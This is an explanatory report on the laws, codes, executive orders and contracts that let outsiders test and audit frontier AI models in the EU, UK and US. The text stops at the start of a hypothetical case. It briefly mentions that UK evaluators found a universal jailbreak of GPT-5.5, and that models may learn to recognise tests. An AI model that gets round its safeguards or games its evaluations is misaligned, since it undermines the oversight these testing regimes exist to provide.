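# Codes of practice and executive standards for authorising external testing and audit of powerful AI systems

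## What is being authorised, and by what kinds of rule

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI models, which can write software, find security flaws and help with scientific research. Each company tests its own models before release. Governments and independent researchers want to test them too, because a company that has spent heavily on a model has reasons to interpret its own test results favourably. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched an institute to press for outside audits of these companies, on the principle that they should not be left to judge their own work (Fortune, 2026).

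Outsiders need permission to test a powerful AI system because the model is usually on the company's own servers, and some of the most important tests would otherwise break the criminal law. Statutes seldom specify who may test, how deeply, and with what precautions. Codes of practice, ministerial regulations, executive orders and contracts set most of these terms.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

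An *external evaluation* is a test of an AI model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards by people outside the company that built it. An *audit* is an independent check of the company's controls, records and claims against stated criteria, and it ends in a conclusion. Roughly speaking, an evaluator questions the model and an auditor questions the company. (The company, when it develops a model and places it on the market, is the *provider*.)

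Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argues that there is very little risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do, reviewed this argument using non-public material from Anthropic and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). Much of the problem was a survey about use of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which reaches the same verdict, objects to the survey's sample size, its framing and the granularity of its questions, and adds that earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

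Objections like these concern Anthropic's reasoning, and METR could raise them without running the model. An external evaluator testing the same claim would give Claude Opus 4.6 a set of research tasks, leave it to work alone, and record which ones it finished. The two exercises can produce different results, because METR's verdict means that Anthropic had not made its case, and the model could still be perfectly safe.

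METR calls its work an "external review". "Audit" would probably overstate it, because METR assessed whether an argument held up, not whether Anthropic had met a standard set by someone else. The distinction is less clear in practice. OpenAI's description of its own use of outsiders lists methodology reviews, which assess how the company measures and interprets risk, alongside sessions in which subject experts probe the model itself.

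### Why an outsider needs permission

Anyone with an account can send questions to a released model, and a good deal of useful testing happens that way. But the provider writes the terms of use and can close the account, and its safeguards block many of the dangerous answers that a tester wants to measure. An account also doesn't let a tester examine a model before release, a version with the safeguards switched off, or the *weights*, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Lawyers and researchers use the term *access level* for how much an evaluator can examine, from queries through an ordinary interface up to weights, source code and internal records. For closed models, the provider controls all access above the lowest level.

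Testers also risk breaking the criminal law. In the United States, 18 U.S.C. 1030 makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation, and an executive order of June 2026 tells the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing it against people who use AI to break into systems. A tester who goes beyond what the provider has allowed therefore has to worry about where authorisation ends. In the United Kingdom, the legal risk is greater for anyone who checks whether an image model will produce sexual images of children, because a positive result means the tester has created one. The House of Lords heard in November 2025 that testers "could be liable to prosecution if they create illegal images during testing", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

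The provider's consent to a test affects these offences differently. Permission from a computer's owner generally removes the offence of unauthorised access, because that offence depends on the lack of permission. Making child abuse images remains an offence even if the company consents, because only the law can authorise it.

### Consent, compulsion and exemption

Most external testing so far depends on the provider's consent. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for national security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also tests models before release and likewise has no power to demand them. In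 remarks carried by ITPro's *Reports* in August 2026, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called this early access "really, really unique" and said only the United States shared it, but he did not rule out a law that would make testing compulsory.

Testing by consent is quick to arrange and can give testers very deep access, but only as far as the provider allows. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the model's safeguards across the board. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. AISI was unable to run the tests that would have verified the final configuration, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word for it. That seems right as far as AISI's evidence goes, though the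 other testers' results are also some evidence.

*Compulsion* removes the provider's right to refuse. The clearest case is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which puts extra safety duties on *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, its category for the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, may evaluate one under *Article 92* (in the European Commission's consolidated text) if the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge whether the provider complies with the Act, or if it is investigating a systemic risk across the Union. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access, including to source code. The request must state its legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the fines for failing to comply.

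Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act of July 2026 requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the threshold at $500 million of revenue in the preceding year and calls the duty the first of its kind in the country. California and New York have laws on the same template, but Illinois added the audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Although the audit is compulsory, developers keep a good deal of say over who examines them because they hire the auditor themselves, whereas an official in Brussels can choose the tester.

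An *exemption* addresses the criminal offences a tester might otherwise commit. Under section 111 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Secretary of State may make regulations that give authorised testers a defence when they investigate whether technology can create prohibited material, such as indecent images of children. An *authorisation* here is an official decision that a named person may carry out stated tests under stated conditions. The defence is available only once the minister has made the regulations and then authorised the tester. The section's list of offences covers obscene, intimate and abusive material but not computer misuse, so it does not protect someone testing a model's hacking skills.

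An exemption also gives a tester no right of access to a model. Even with a complete defence to every image offence, a tester would need the company's agreement to examine an unreleased model, or would have to use one whose weights are already public. Article 92 provides for access, but its text contains no defence to criminal offences. A serious test of a dangerous capability may well need both an exemption and a separate route to access.

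### The ladder of rules

Consent, compulsion and exemption can each appear in several kinds of document, which can be ranked from hardest to easiest to change.

A **statute** comes from a legislature. Either chamber can block it, and a US president or governor can veto it, subject to an override. Changing it means repeating the whole process. The UK testing power moved fast for a statute, helped by being part of a large bill already before Parliament. Peers were debating the amendment on 27 November 2025, the bill became law on 29 April 2026, as Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) records, and the section came into force two months later. Illinois gave developers more time. Its act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit duty a year after that, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

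A **delegated instrument** is a rule that an executive body makes under a statutory power. Constitutional limits on how much a statute may delegate vary by country. The EU has two main kinds, which Lexis+ distinguishes by purpose. A *delegated act* amends or adds to non-essential parts of a law, and an *implementing act* ensures that the law is applied uniformly. The European Parliament or the Council of member states can object to a delegated act. For an implementing act on model evaluations, a committee of national representatives votes on the Commission's draft, and a qualified majority against it stops the Commission unless an appeal committee decides otherwise. British ministers lay their regulations before Parliament, which can reject them but not normally amend them. The minister must also consult the Scottish Ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice on defences for testing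 that touch devolved matters, though neither has a veto.

Delegated instruments are not always quick to produce. The AI Act dates from 13 June 2024, and Article 92 required the Commission to adopt an implementing act on evaluations but set no deadline. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) followed more than two years later, on 20 July 2026. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. An executive body can block a rule of this kind without a vote by not writing it. Once the rule is written, amending it should take months rather than years.

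A **code of practice** describes a way of meeting a legal duty. It usually binds nobody by itself, but a statute gives it some effect. Independent experts drafted the EU's code for general-purpose models, and the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, then confirmed that providers could use it to demonstrate compliance. The Commission and the Board are the main gatekeepers because they could have withheld that confirmation. A provider that declines to sign must prove compliance some other way. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) does not list Meta as a signatory, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Revising a code needs no vote in a legislature, but a revision that the large providers refuse to sign would be of little use.

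An **administrative decision** applies a rule to a named person or company. When the Commission demands access to a particular model, its decision must specify the technical means, the conditions and the time limit. A British authorisation would be another example, and the regulations may let the minister vary, suspend or withdraw it. Officials can take such decisions in days or weeks if they have the staff. The usual obstacle is a court challenge from the company concerned.

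The **contract** is the weakest form of authorisation. Either of the two parties can refuse it, they can change it whenever they both agree, and it binds no one else. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, they may see unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the engineers responsible. On paper this is some of the deepest access any outsider has had, so access can be deep even when the legal right to it is weak.

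*Executive standards* sit beside the ladder because a government sets them on its own authority, without new legislation. They can change quickly. President Trump planned to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology leaders and his former AI adviser David Sacks (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. The version he signed on 2 June, less than a fortnight later, allows 30, and no legislature voted on the change. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR Group, 2026) lists it as one of two notable differences between the versions. A later president can revoke the order just as easily. The order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation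 and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), says that it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing, and it gives outsiders no rights they could enforce in court.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is looser still. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary promise of internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord may become binding, since the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, as Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports. For now, its deadlines are set in meetings. At one on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

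### The main instruments in December 2026

| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | 13 June 2024 | Statute; fines for refusing access | Compulsion |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | 10 July 2025 | Voluntary code; signatories can use it to show compliance with the AI Act | Consent, by signing |
| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026, sections 111–112 | Law on 29 April 2026; in force 29 June 2026 | Statute; the defence itself depends on regulations | Exemption |
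| US Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | Executive standard; directs federal agencies, voluntary for developers | Consent |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | July 2026; audits from 1 January 2028 | State statute | Compulsion |
| Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 | 20 July 2026; in force 10 August 2026 | Binding delegated instrument | Compulsion |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | Executive standard; voluntary | Consent |
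| CAISI testing agreements | Begun under the Biden administration | Voluntary agreements with individual developers | Consent |
| OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators | November 2026 | Contract | Consent |

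## Deciding what belongs in the statute and what can be left to the executive

Whoever drafts a testing law must decide which terms the legislature will fix and which it will leave to ministers, regulators or outside experts. Testing rules fixed in too much detail may be out of date before anyone uses them. But if the statute leaves too much open, a court may strike the scheme down, or a later government may remove its main requirements without passing a law. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States all allow delegation within limits, though in the UK the limits on Parliament are political rather than legal.

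### The European Union

The EU's delegated acts rest on Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and its implementing acts on Article 291. Under either article, a law's essential elements must stay in the law itself. The Council of the European Union's *Non-binding criteria for the application of Articles 290 and 291* (2019), which the Parliament and the Commission also agreed to, explain this rule using the Court of Justice's case law. The legislature can't leave political choices to the Commission, such as how to weigh conflicting interests.

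In *Parliament v Council* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice annulled rules for patrols at the EU's sea borders, which the Council had adopted under a power in an earlier law. The rules let border guards board ships and detain people, and the Court held that the legislature itself had to decide on powers this intrusive. By analogy, a rule letting evaluators search a company's offices or copy its model weights probably belongs in the statute itself.

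EU law required energy labels to show what an appliance consumes in use, but the Commission's delegated act had laboratories test vacuum cleaners with an empty dust container. Dyson objected that vacuum cleaners fill with dust in use. In *Dyson v Commission* (2017), the Court of Justice held that the words about use were an essential element of the law, which the Commission had to respect, and in 2018 the General Court annulled the labelling rules. Similarly, if an AI law told the Commission to measure a model's risks "as deployed", a court could annul a delegated act that had evaluators test the model without the web browser and coding tools that customers give it.

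A law that leaves something to the Commission must also specify whether the Commission should use a delegated act or an implementing act. Under the criteria, a delegated act is for adding content to the law, and an implementing act is for settling how to apply a law that is already precise. A delegated act can't deal with a single named person, so permission for one evaluator would have to be an implementing act. The distinction is often hard to draw. Craig, in *Delegated and Implementing Acts*, calls it a "fragile divide", and Campo (2021), in *Delegated versus implementing acts*, sets out to explain why the EU institutions disagree about it. The choice matters because Parliament and the Council can veto only delegated acts, and they have two months to do so, according to KAN's *Use of delegated acts in European legislation*. The AI Act seems right to use an implementing act for evaluations,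 because Article 92 already settles who may order an evaluation and on what grounds.

Tighter limits apply when an EU institution delegates power to an outside body. In *Meroni* (1958), an Italian steelmaker challenged its bill under a levy on scrap metal. The High Authority of the Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had left two private-law bodies to run the levy. The Court ruled that an institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it can check against objective criteria. It may not delegate a wide discretion that amounts to making policy.

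The Court was more permissive in 2014, when the UK challenged the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, to ban short selling in an emergency. Short selling means selling borrowed shares in the hope that their price will fall. The Court upheld the power because the law listed the conditions for a ban, required ESMA to consult others first and made any ban temporary. ESMA was also a public body whose decisions companies could challenge in the EU courts.

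An EU agency for AI testing could therefore have real powers, perhaps including a power to halt a dangerous test, if the law listed the grounds for using them. A private evaluator is closer to the scrap metal bodies in *Meroni*. It can run tests and report what it measured, but the Commission should decide whether the provider has broken the law.

Technical standards are an awkward case because private organisations write them and the law then relies on them. *James Elliott* (2016) arose from a youth centre in Dublin whose floors and ceilings cracked because of the stone underneath. The Court of Justice held that it could interpret the European standard for that stone, even though a private body had written it, because the standard was part of EU law. The Commission had requested the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and products that met it were presumed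 to comply with the law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit groups had asked for free copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Court built on its earlier ruling and held that the public interest in knowing the law outweighed the standards body's commercial interest in selling the standards.

Anyone who puts AI tests into a standard of this kind should expect the public to be able to read it. Public access is fine for rules about record-keeping or the independence of evaluators, but publishing the test questions would be a mistake because a developer could train a model to pass them. It is unclear whether the same reasoning extends to the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but the Commission's approval gives it some of the legal effect that mattered in *James Elliott*.

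### The United Kingdom

British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament for delegating too much, but they can and do quash regulations that go beyond the power in the Act. In 2016, for example, the Supreme Court held that the Lord Chancellor could not use a power in a legal aid Act to deny civil legal aid to people who failed a residence test.

Parliament's control depends on the procedure that the Act specifies. Under the *negative* procedure, regulations usually become law when the minister makes them and stay in force unless either House objects. Under the *affirmative* procedure, both Houses usually have to approve a draft first. An urgent variant lets the minister make the rule at once and seek approval afterwards, usually within 28 or 40 days, which could be useful if a dangerous gap appeared in the rules for containing a test. Members who dislike one paragraph have to reject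 the whole text, and they hardly ever do. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *Democracy Denied* (2021) found that since 1968 the Lords had defeated the government on only six motions, concerning five instruments.

Some Acts let ministers amend or repeal an Act by regulations. Lawyers call this a *Henry VIII power*, after the king's preference for ruling by proclamation. The committee accepts that such powers are sometimes appropriate, but it presumes that they should require the affirmative procedure and rejects any that a department wants "just in case".

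The committee is harder on skeleton bills, which the Hansard Society, a parliamentary research group, says contain "powers rather than policy". The committee's rule is that a bill should set out the main points of policy and leave only the detailed implementation to ministers. A one-page AI bill allowing the Secretary of State to "make provision about the testing of advanced models" would break that rule. But ministers can ignore the committee. A former chair estimated that governments accepted about 66% of its recommendations, and in the 2019–21 session the figure fell to about 30%. A sister committee wanted a special procedure for skeleton bills. The government refused, arguing that Parliament can already judge each bill on its merits, according to Hansard's *Democracy Denied (DPRRC Report) Debate* (2023).

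The committee also objects to "disguised" legislation, meaning codes of practice, directions and guidance that work like law but often escape parliamentary scrutiny. A code is less worrying if people are free to depart from it. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate* (2026) records Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, saying that the codes planned under that bill would set out approaches to compliance but not the only ones. The same concern applies, however, if departing from a code is so risky or expensive that no company does it.

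### The United States

Congress may give an agency discretion as long as it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The US Supreme Court restated this test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, saying that a statute has to show what the agency is meant to achieve and how far its powers extend. The Harvard Law Review's note *FCC v. Consumers' Research* calls this *nondelegation doctrine* "remarkably lax" and counts only two statutes that the Court has struck down under it, both in 1935. A statute that told an agency to have AI models tested for listed catastrophic risks would very probably meet this test.

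Congress has less room to give power to private companies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and the miners agree on hours and wages that bound every other producer. The Court objected above all to letting companies regulate their own competitors.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* shows how a private body can lawfully assist a regulator. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects a levy from telecommunications companies to subsidise services, and a private company helps calculate what they owe. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC’s Universal Service Fund* (2025) reports that the US Supreme Court upheld the arrangement by 6–3 on 27 June 2025. Supreme Court Case Tracker's *Federal Communications Commission, et al., Petitioners v. Consumers' Research, et al* attributes the decision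 partly to the FCC's ultimate authority over the company. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers’ Research* calls the company's members "self-interested industry insiders". The complaint has some force, since the company's projections take effect if the FCC does nothing for fourteen days.

An agency that relied on a private body to write AI tests would be legally safer if it had to approve each test in a reasoned decision. The federal nondelegation doctrine restrains only Congress, so a state scheme, such as the private certification proposed in California's SB 813, would instead have to satisfy the state's constitution and the federal guarantee of due process.

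The wording of the statute matters more than it used to. For forty years, American courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute under the *Chevron* doctrine. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright* (2024), and judges now decide what a statute means. If Congress required "adequate external evaluation" without saying more, a judge would decide what was adequate. But the Court accepted that Congress can expressly authorise an agency to define a term, so the drafter should add "as the agency defines by rule". Under the *major questions* doctrine, an agency also needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. A post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, suggests that these two changes are probably why the Court left the nondelegation doctrine unchanged in 2025.

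A president acting without Congress can do much less. When President Truman ordered the seizure of steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown* (1952) that his authority had to come from the Constitution or an Act of Congress, and that neither authorised the seizure. A president can direct federal agencies and set terms for what the government buys, but needs a statute to impose a new duty on private companies. President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require AI developers to report on their largest training runs. The June 2026 order makes participation voluntary for developers.

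### The case for delegating, and the case against

Speed, the usual argument for delegation, is a good reason to delegate terms that will keep changing but a weak one for terms that the legislature needs to settle once. A test can become useless within months, for instance because models have learned to recognise it, and a legislature can't pass an Act each time. Delegation saves time when a rule has to be amended for the third or fourth time. The first version of a delegated rule can take longer than an Act, and the Commission's evaluation rules took longer than the British testing power. The Lords committee adds that Parliament also legislated quickly for Brexit and the pandemic.

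Legislators also lack the time to examine technical detail. The Lords committee's predecessor argued in 1993 that Parliament could not scrutinise the "ever-increasing mass of detail" if all of it had to go into Acts. That argument surely applies to the format for test logs, but a number that looks technical can reflect a policy choice. Suppose a rule lets a company release a model as long as it helps a novice with no more than a tenth of the steps in making a pathogen. Scientists can measure the fraction, but they have no special authority to decide that a tenth is acceptable.

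The main objection to leaving matters to the executive is weak scrutiny, and the voting record in the Lords supports it. Defenders answer that most scrutiny takes effect before any vote. One peer claimed in the 2023 Hansard debate that 90% of the changes the Lords secure come from winning the argument, but that figure looks like a guess. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee quotes better evidence from Sir Richard Heaton, then the government's chief legislative drafter, who is easier to believe because he was describing his own side's habits. He recalled that before the committee existed, officials would ask for a clause that "broadly speaking allowed you to do what you liked", and that once it was set up they thought quite carefully about the powers they requested.

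None of this helps if Parliament can't see the rule, and tests for hacking or weapons skills will often be secret. In February 2026 an MP asked the minister in charge of the cyber security bill whether some part of Parliament could scrutinise government directions that had been redacted for national security. The minister said yes, but a letter nine days later said only that alternative options for scrutiny "could be used", according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026). A testing law could avoid this uncertainty by naming the parliamentary committee that will see secret authorisations.

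Leaving technical rules to the executive also risks regulatory capture. AI developers employ many of the people who understand the models, so whoever writes the rules will depend on them for information and perhaps for staff. But companies lobby legislatures too, and a regulator may resist them better than a legislator who considers the subject once a year, but only if it has its own experts. Publishing drafts and listing whom the drafters met would probably do more to prevent capture than moving the detail into an Act.

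Finally, if a minister can write a rule quickly, a later minister can delete it quickly. The Lords committee judges each power by what any future government could do with it, whatever the present one intends. For example, pension funds in Britain had promised under a voluntary accord to put a share of their money into private markets, and the government sought a reserve power in a pensions bill to compel them if they missed their targets. Critics complained in City AM's *House of Lords warns ministers’ pension power grab ‘dangerous and unjustified’* that ministers could use the power to direct investment far beyond the accord. The pensions minister promised to put its limits beyond doubt. A government that wanted a similar power to back a voluntary AI testing accord would be wise to write the limits into the bill from the start.

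Easy reversal is also useful, because early AI testing rules will contain mistakes. A sensible compromise is to put a minimum in the statute, such as one external evaluation before release, and let the executive add to it but not go below it.

### Sorting ten clauses

The table divides ten clauses of a hypothetical law between the statute and the executive. The law would let an official order a provider to admit evaluators, and it would protect those evaluators from prosecution.

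| Clause | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Providers must admit evaluators | Statute | The duty overrides a company's control of its property and secrets, which is a political choice |
| Which models the law covers | Statute for the definition; delegated instrument for any numerical threshold | The definition decides who bears the duty, but a number will date quickly |
| Which offences the law lifts for testers | Statute | Setting aside the criminal law needs the legislature's consent |
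| The deepest access level an official may order | Statute | Handing over weights or source code is the greatest intrusion on the provider |
| Qualifications for evaluators | Delegated instrument | One standard should apply to every applicant, and it will change as the field matures |
| Which named evaluators may test | Administrative decision | The answer depends on facts about one applicant and may have to change overnight |
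| Precautions for containing a test | Delegated instrument | The detail is technical, but every evaluator needs the same minimum |
| Rate limits during a test | Administrative decision, under a principle in the delegated instrument | The right number depends on the model and the test |
| Fees for an authorisation | Delegated instrument | The statute can limit fees to recovering costs, which leaves only arithmetic |
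| Maximum penalties | Statute | People should know from the Act how severely a court can punish them |

A fixed list of offences would develop gaps as criminal law changes. A narrow power to update the list by affirmative regulations solves this, and the UK testing power has one. In its *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), the Scottish Parliament's Delegated Powers and Law Reform Committee proposed the same arrangement for a different part of that bill, on registered sex offenders. It wanted a definition in the bill itself, with a power to amend it.

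Naming the evaluators is easier to leave to officials. The UK Government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) argues that the people who need authorisation will change and that delay in authorising them could leave a gap in testing. That argument is sound as long as the criteria for authorisation are public. Without published criteria, an official could favour evaluators whom the companies like, and a rejected applicant would have no basis for an appeal.

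A *rate limit* is a cap on how many requests a user may send to a model in a given time. Providers use rate limits to share out computing capacity and prevent abuse, but they can also make a test too slow to be useful. An evaluation with 100,000 prompts takes about 28 hours at 60 prompts a minute and about two weeks at five a minute. The legislature should not set this figure in the statute. Leaving it to the provider would be worse, since the provider could satisfy every duty in the Act and still delay the test past its deadline. The delegated instrument should therefore require limits that allow the evaluator to finish by the deadline, and the official ordering the test can set the figure.

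Drafters most often go wrong on penalties. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a campaign group's draft, sets its heaviest penalties in its own text: up to life imprisonment for individuals and, for companies, a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. But for the offence of failing to take precautions that the minister prescribes, it leaves both the cash maximum and the percentage of turnover to regulations. The minister would therefore write the rule and also set the maximum fine for breaking it. The Lords committee expects a bill to state the maximum penalty except in exceptional circumstances, and expects a compelling justification whenever regulations set the ingredients of an offence.

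The bill should state the maximum penalty, which is an easy fix. The drafter can check it by asking whether it is in line with the penalties for comparable offences, as the UK Government's *Introducing or amending criminal offences or penalties* suggests. Regulations can then raise the cash figure with inflation. A witness told a committee of the UK Parliament that this kind of power was unlikely to cause much concern.

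ControlAI's draft handles the precautions themselves better. Before making the regulations, the minister must give Parliament a written assessment of what threats they address, how each precaution reduces the risk, and why the regulations restrict no more than necessary. A testing law could usefully copy this for its containment rules, although the draft's requirement to review the assessment at least every six months might strain a small department.

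Some entries would change outside the UK. The EU would find it hard to lift offences directly because member states define most of them, so an EU law would probably have to require member states to create exemptions. In the United States, Congress could lift the federal computer offence, but testers would still face state computer crime laws unless Congress overrode those too.

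## Writing technical requirements into a code of practice

In the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, thirteen outside experts wrote many of the terms that the EU's AI Act leaves open for the most capable AI models on the EU market. The code's safety and security chapter turns a short duty in the Act into detailed instructions for assessing a model, and companies that sign it agree to let outsiders do some of the testing.

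Article 55 of the Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to evaluate the model by methods that reflect the state of the art, including *adversarial testing*, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. The article doesn't specify who should run the tests. A recital, which helps courts interpret the Act but imposes no duties, mentions external testing as one option alongside internal testing. When the first draft of the code appeared in November 2024, The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* pointed out that the Act did not provide for the kind of external tests the draft proposed. A company that signs the code therefore accepts outside testing that the Act does not clearly require.

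### Who wrote the code

Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate codes of practice. Providers may take part in drawing up a code, and academics, civil society groups and other experts may support the work. If no adequate code had been ready by August 2025, the Commission could have set common rules through an implementing act. This gave companies a reason to negotiate the code, even though signing it was voluntary.

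The AI Office chose the thirteen experts and did not pay them. Most had backgrounds in computer science or AI governance. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Unlike European standards bodies, which work by consensus, the experts could and sometimes did write rules that many participants disliked.

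AI developers had separate workshops with the drafters, while most other participants met the drafters in large online sessions where few could speak. There is a fair argument for this, since the developers know the models best and only they could sign the code. The workshops also gave developers extra influence over a duty to let outsiders test their products.

The drafters finished on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. On 1 August, a day before the Act's rules for these models began to apply, the Commission published an opinion that the code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports. The AI Board made a separate assessment. Three weeks is quick for reviewing a text of this length, but the Commission's AI Office had organised the drafting and given legal advice throughout. Because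 of that involvement, the Commission's opinion was hardly an independent check.

### How the testing duty changed

The first draft called for independent expert testing before a model's release and named the AI Office as a possible tester. Companies resisted. In March 2025 the *Position Statement* from interface, a European think tank that favours external assessment, called the question "fiercely contested".

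The drafters' notes in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* record the main complaints. Some participants thought there were too few competent evaluators, so the drafters postponed the duty until November 2025. Others objected to naming the AI Office as a potential evaluator, and the drafters replied that providers could choose their own evaluators. The drafters also dropped the key performance indicators that the second draft attached to each commitment, partly because some readers mistook them for compulsory rules.

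The final text changed the duty again.

| Point | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the text | A commitment of its own | Part of an appendix on model evaluations |
| What outsiders do | Assess systemic risks, including by testing the model | Test the model |
| Start date | 2 November 2025 | No separate date |
| When a new model is "similarly safe" to an older one | Benchmark scores are no higher, and the model has no additional capabilities | Scores are no higher within a negligible margin; minor gains that add no material risk do not count |
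| Public call for evaluators | At least two weeks | 20 business days, given as an example |
| AI Office recognition of evaluators | One way for an evaluator to qualify | Absent |
| Security goal for model weights | At least level 3 on a scale by RAND, a US research organisation | The provider sets the goal, which must cover certain kinds of attacker |

The drafters made the duty stricter in some ways by removing the grace period, lengthening the suggested search and deleting a separate exemption for models that a provider had derived from a safe one. But the looser test of similarity gives providers more room to skip external testing. The narrower description of what outsiders do is also a loss, because the final text doesn't require anyone outside the company to review its reasoning about risk, which METR did for Anthropic.

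### What a signature is worth

A signatory can use the code to demonstrate compliance with the law, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state at the start of the safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The AI Office could accept that a company had followed every measure and still find that it had broken the law. In practice, signatories benefit from less paperwork and from an AI Office that concentrates on whether they are keeping their commitments.

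A *harmonised standard*, the kind of technical standard at issue in *James Elliott*, would give companies more legal protection than a code. A provider that meets one has a *presumption of conformity*, which means the authorities must treat it as compliant on the points the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Under Article 55, providers may rely on a code only until a harmonised standard appears, so the code's drafters saw it as a possible bridge to one.

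A provider that doesn't sign the code must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, the provider has to explain to the AI Office how its own measures ensure compliance. Meta, which hasn't signed, could argue that thorough internal testing is adequate because Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators. The AI Office might answer that the state of the art now includes external testing. Both arguments seem reasonable, so a provider that wants to avoid outside evaluators has some reason not to sign.

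The Commission could narrow that gap. Article 56 allows it to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU. Latham & Watkins describe the code as already having general validity, but they seem to have confused this with a finding of adequacy, since the Commission calls the code only an adequate voluntary tool. The Act doesn't define what general validity would change. On the strongest reading, the code would become the only accepted way to show compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign. A company could then object that the Commission had made external testing compulsory, which is arguably an essential element that belongs in the Act itself.

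### The duty in Appendix 3.5

Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter requires a signatory to ensure that qualified independent evaluators, in addition to its own staff, test the model for each systemic risk. Four risks are always included: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The signatory must add any others it identifies.

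Evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and proper information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. The company must give them adequate access, information and time, and Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The company may not store or analyse the test questions and the model's answers unless the evaluators agree. This helps keep the tests usable on the company's next model.

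A company is exempt from external testing for a given risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or if the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one.

### One company's way through, and its ways out

Suppose a company called Halden has signed the code and plans to release a model called H5 in May 2027. Its previous model, H4, went on sale in June 2025.

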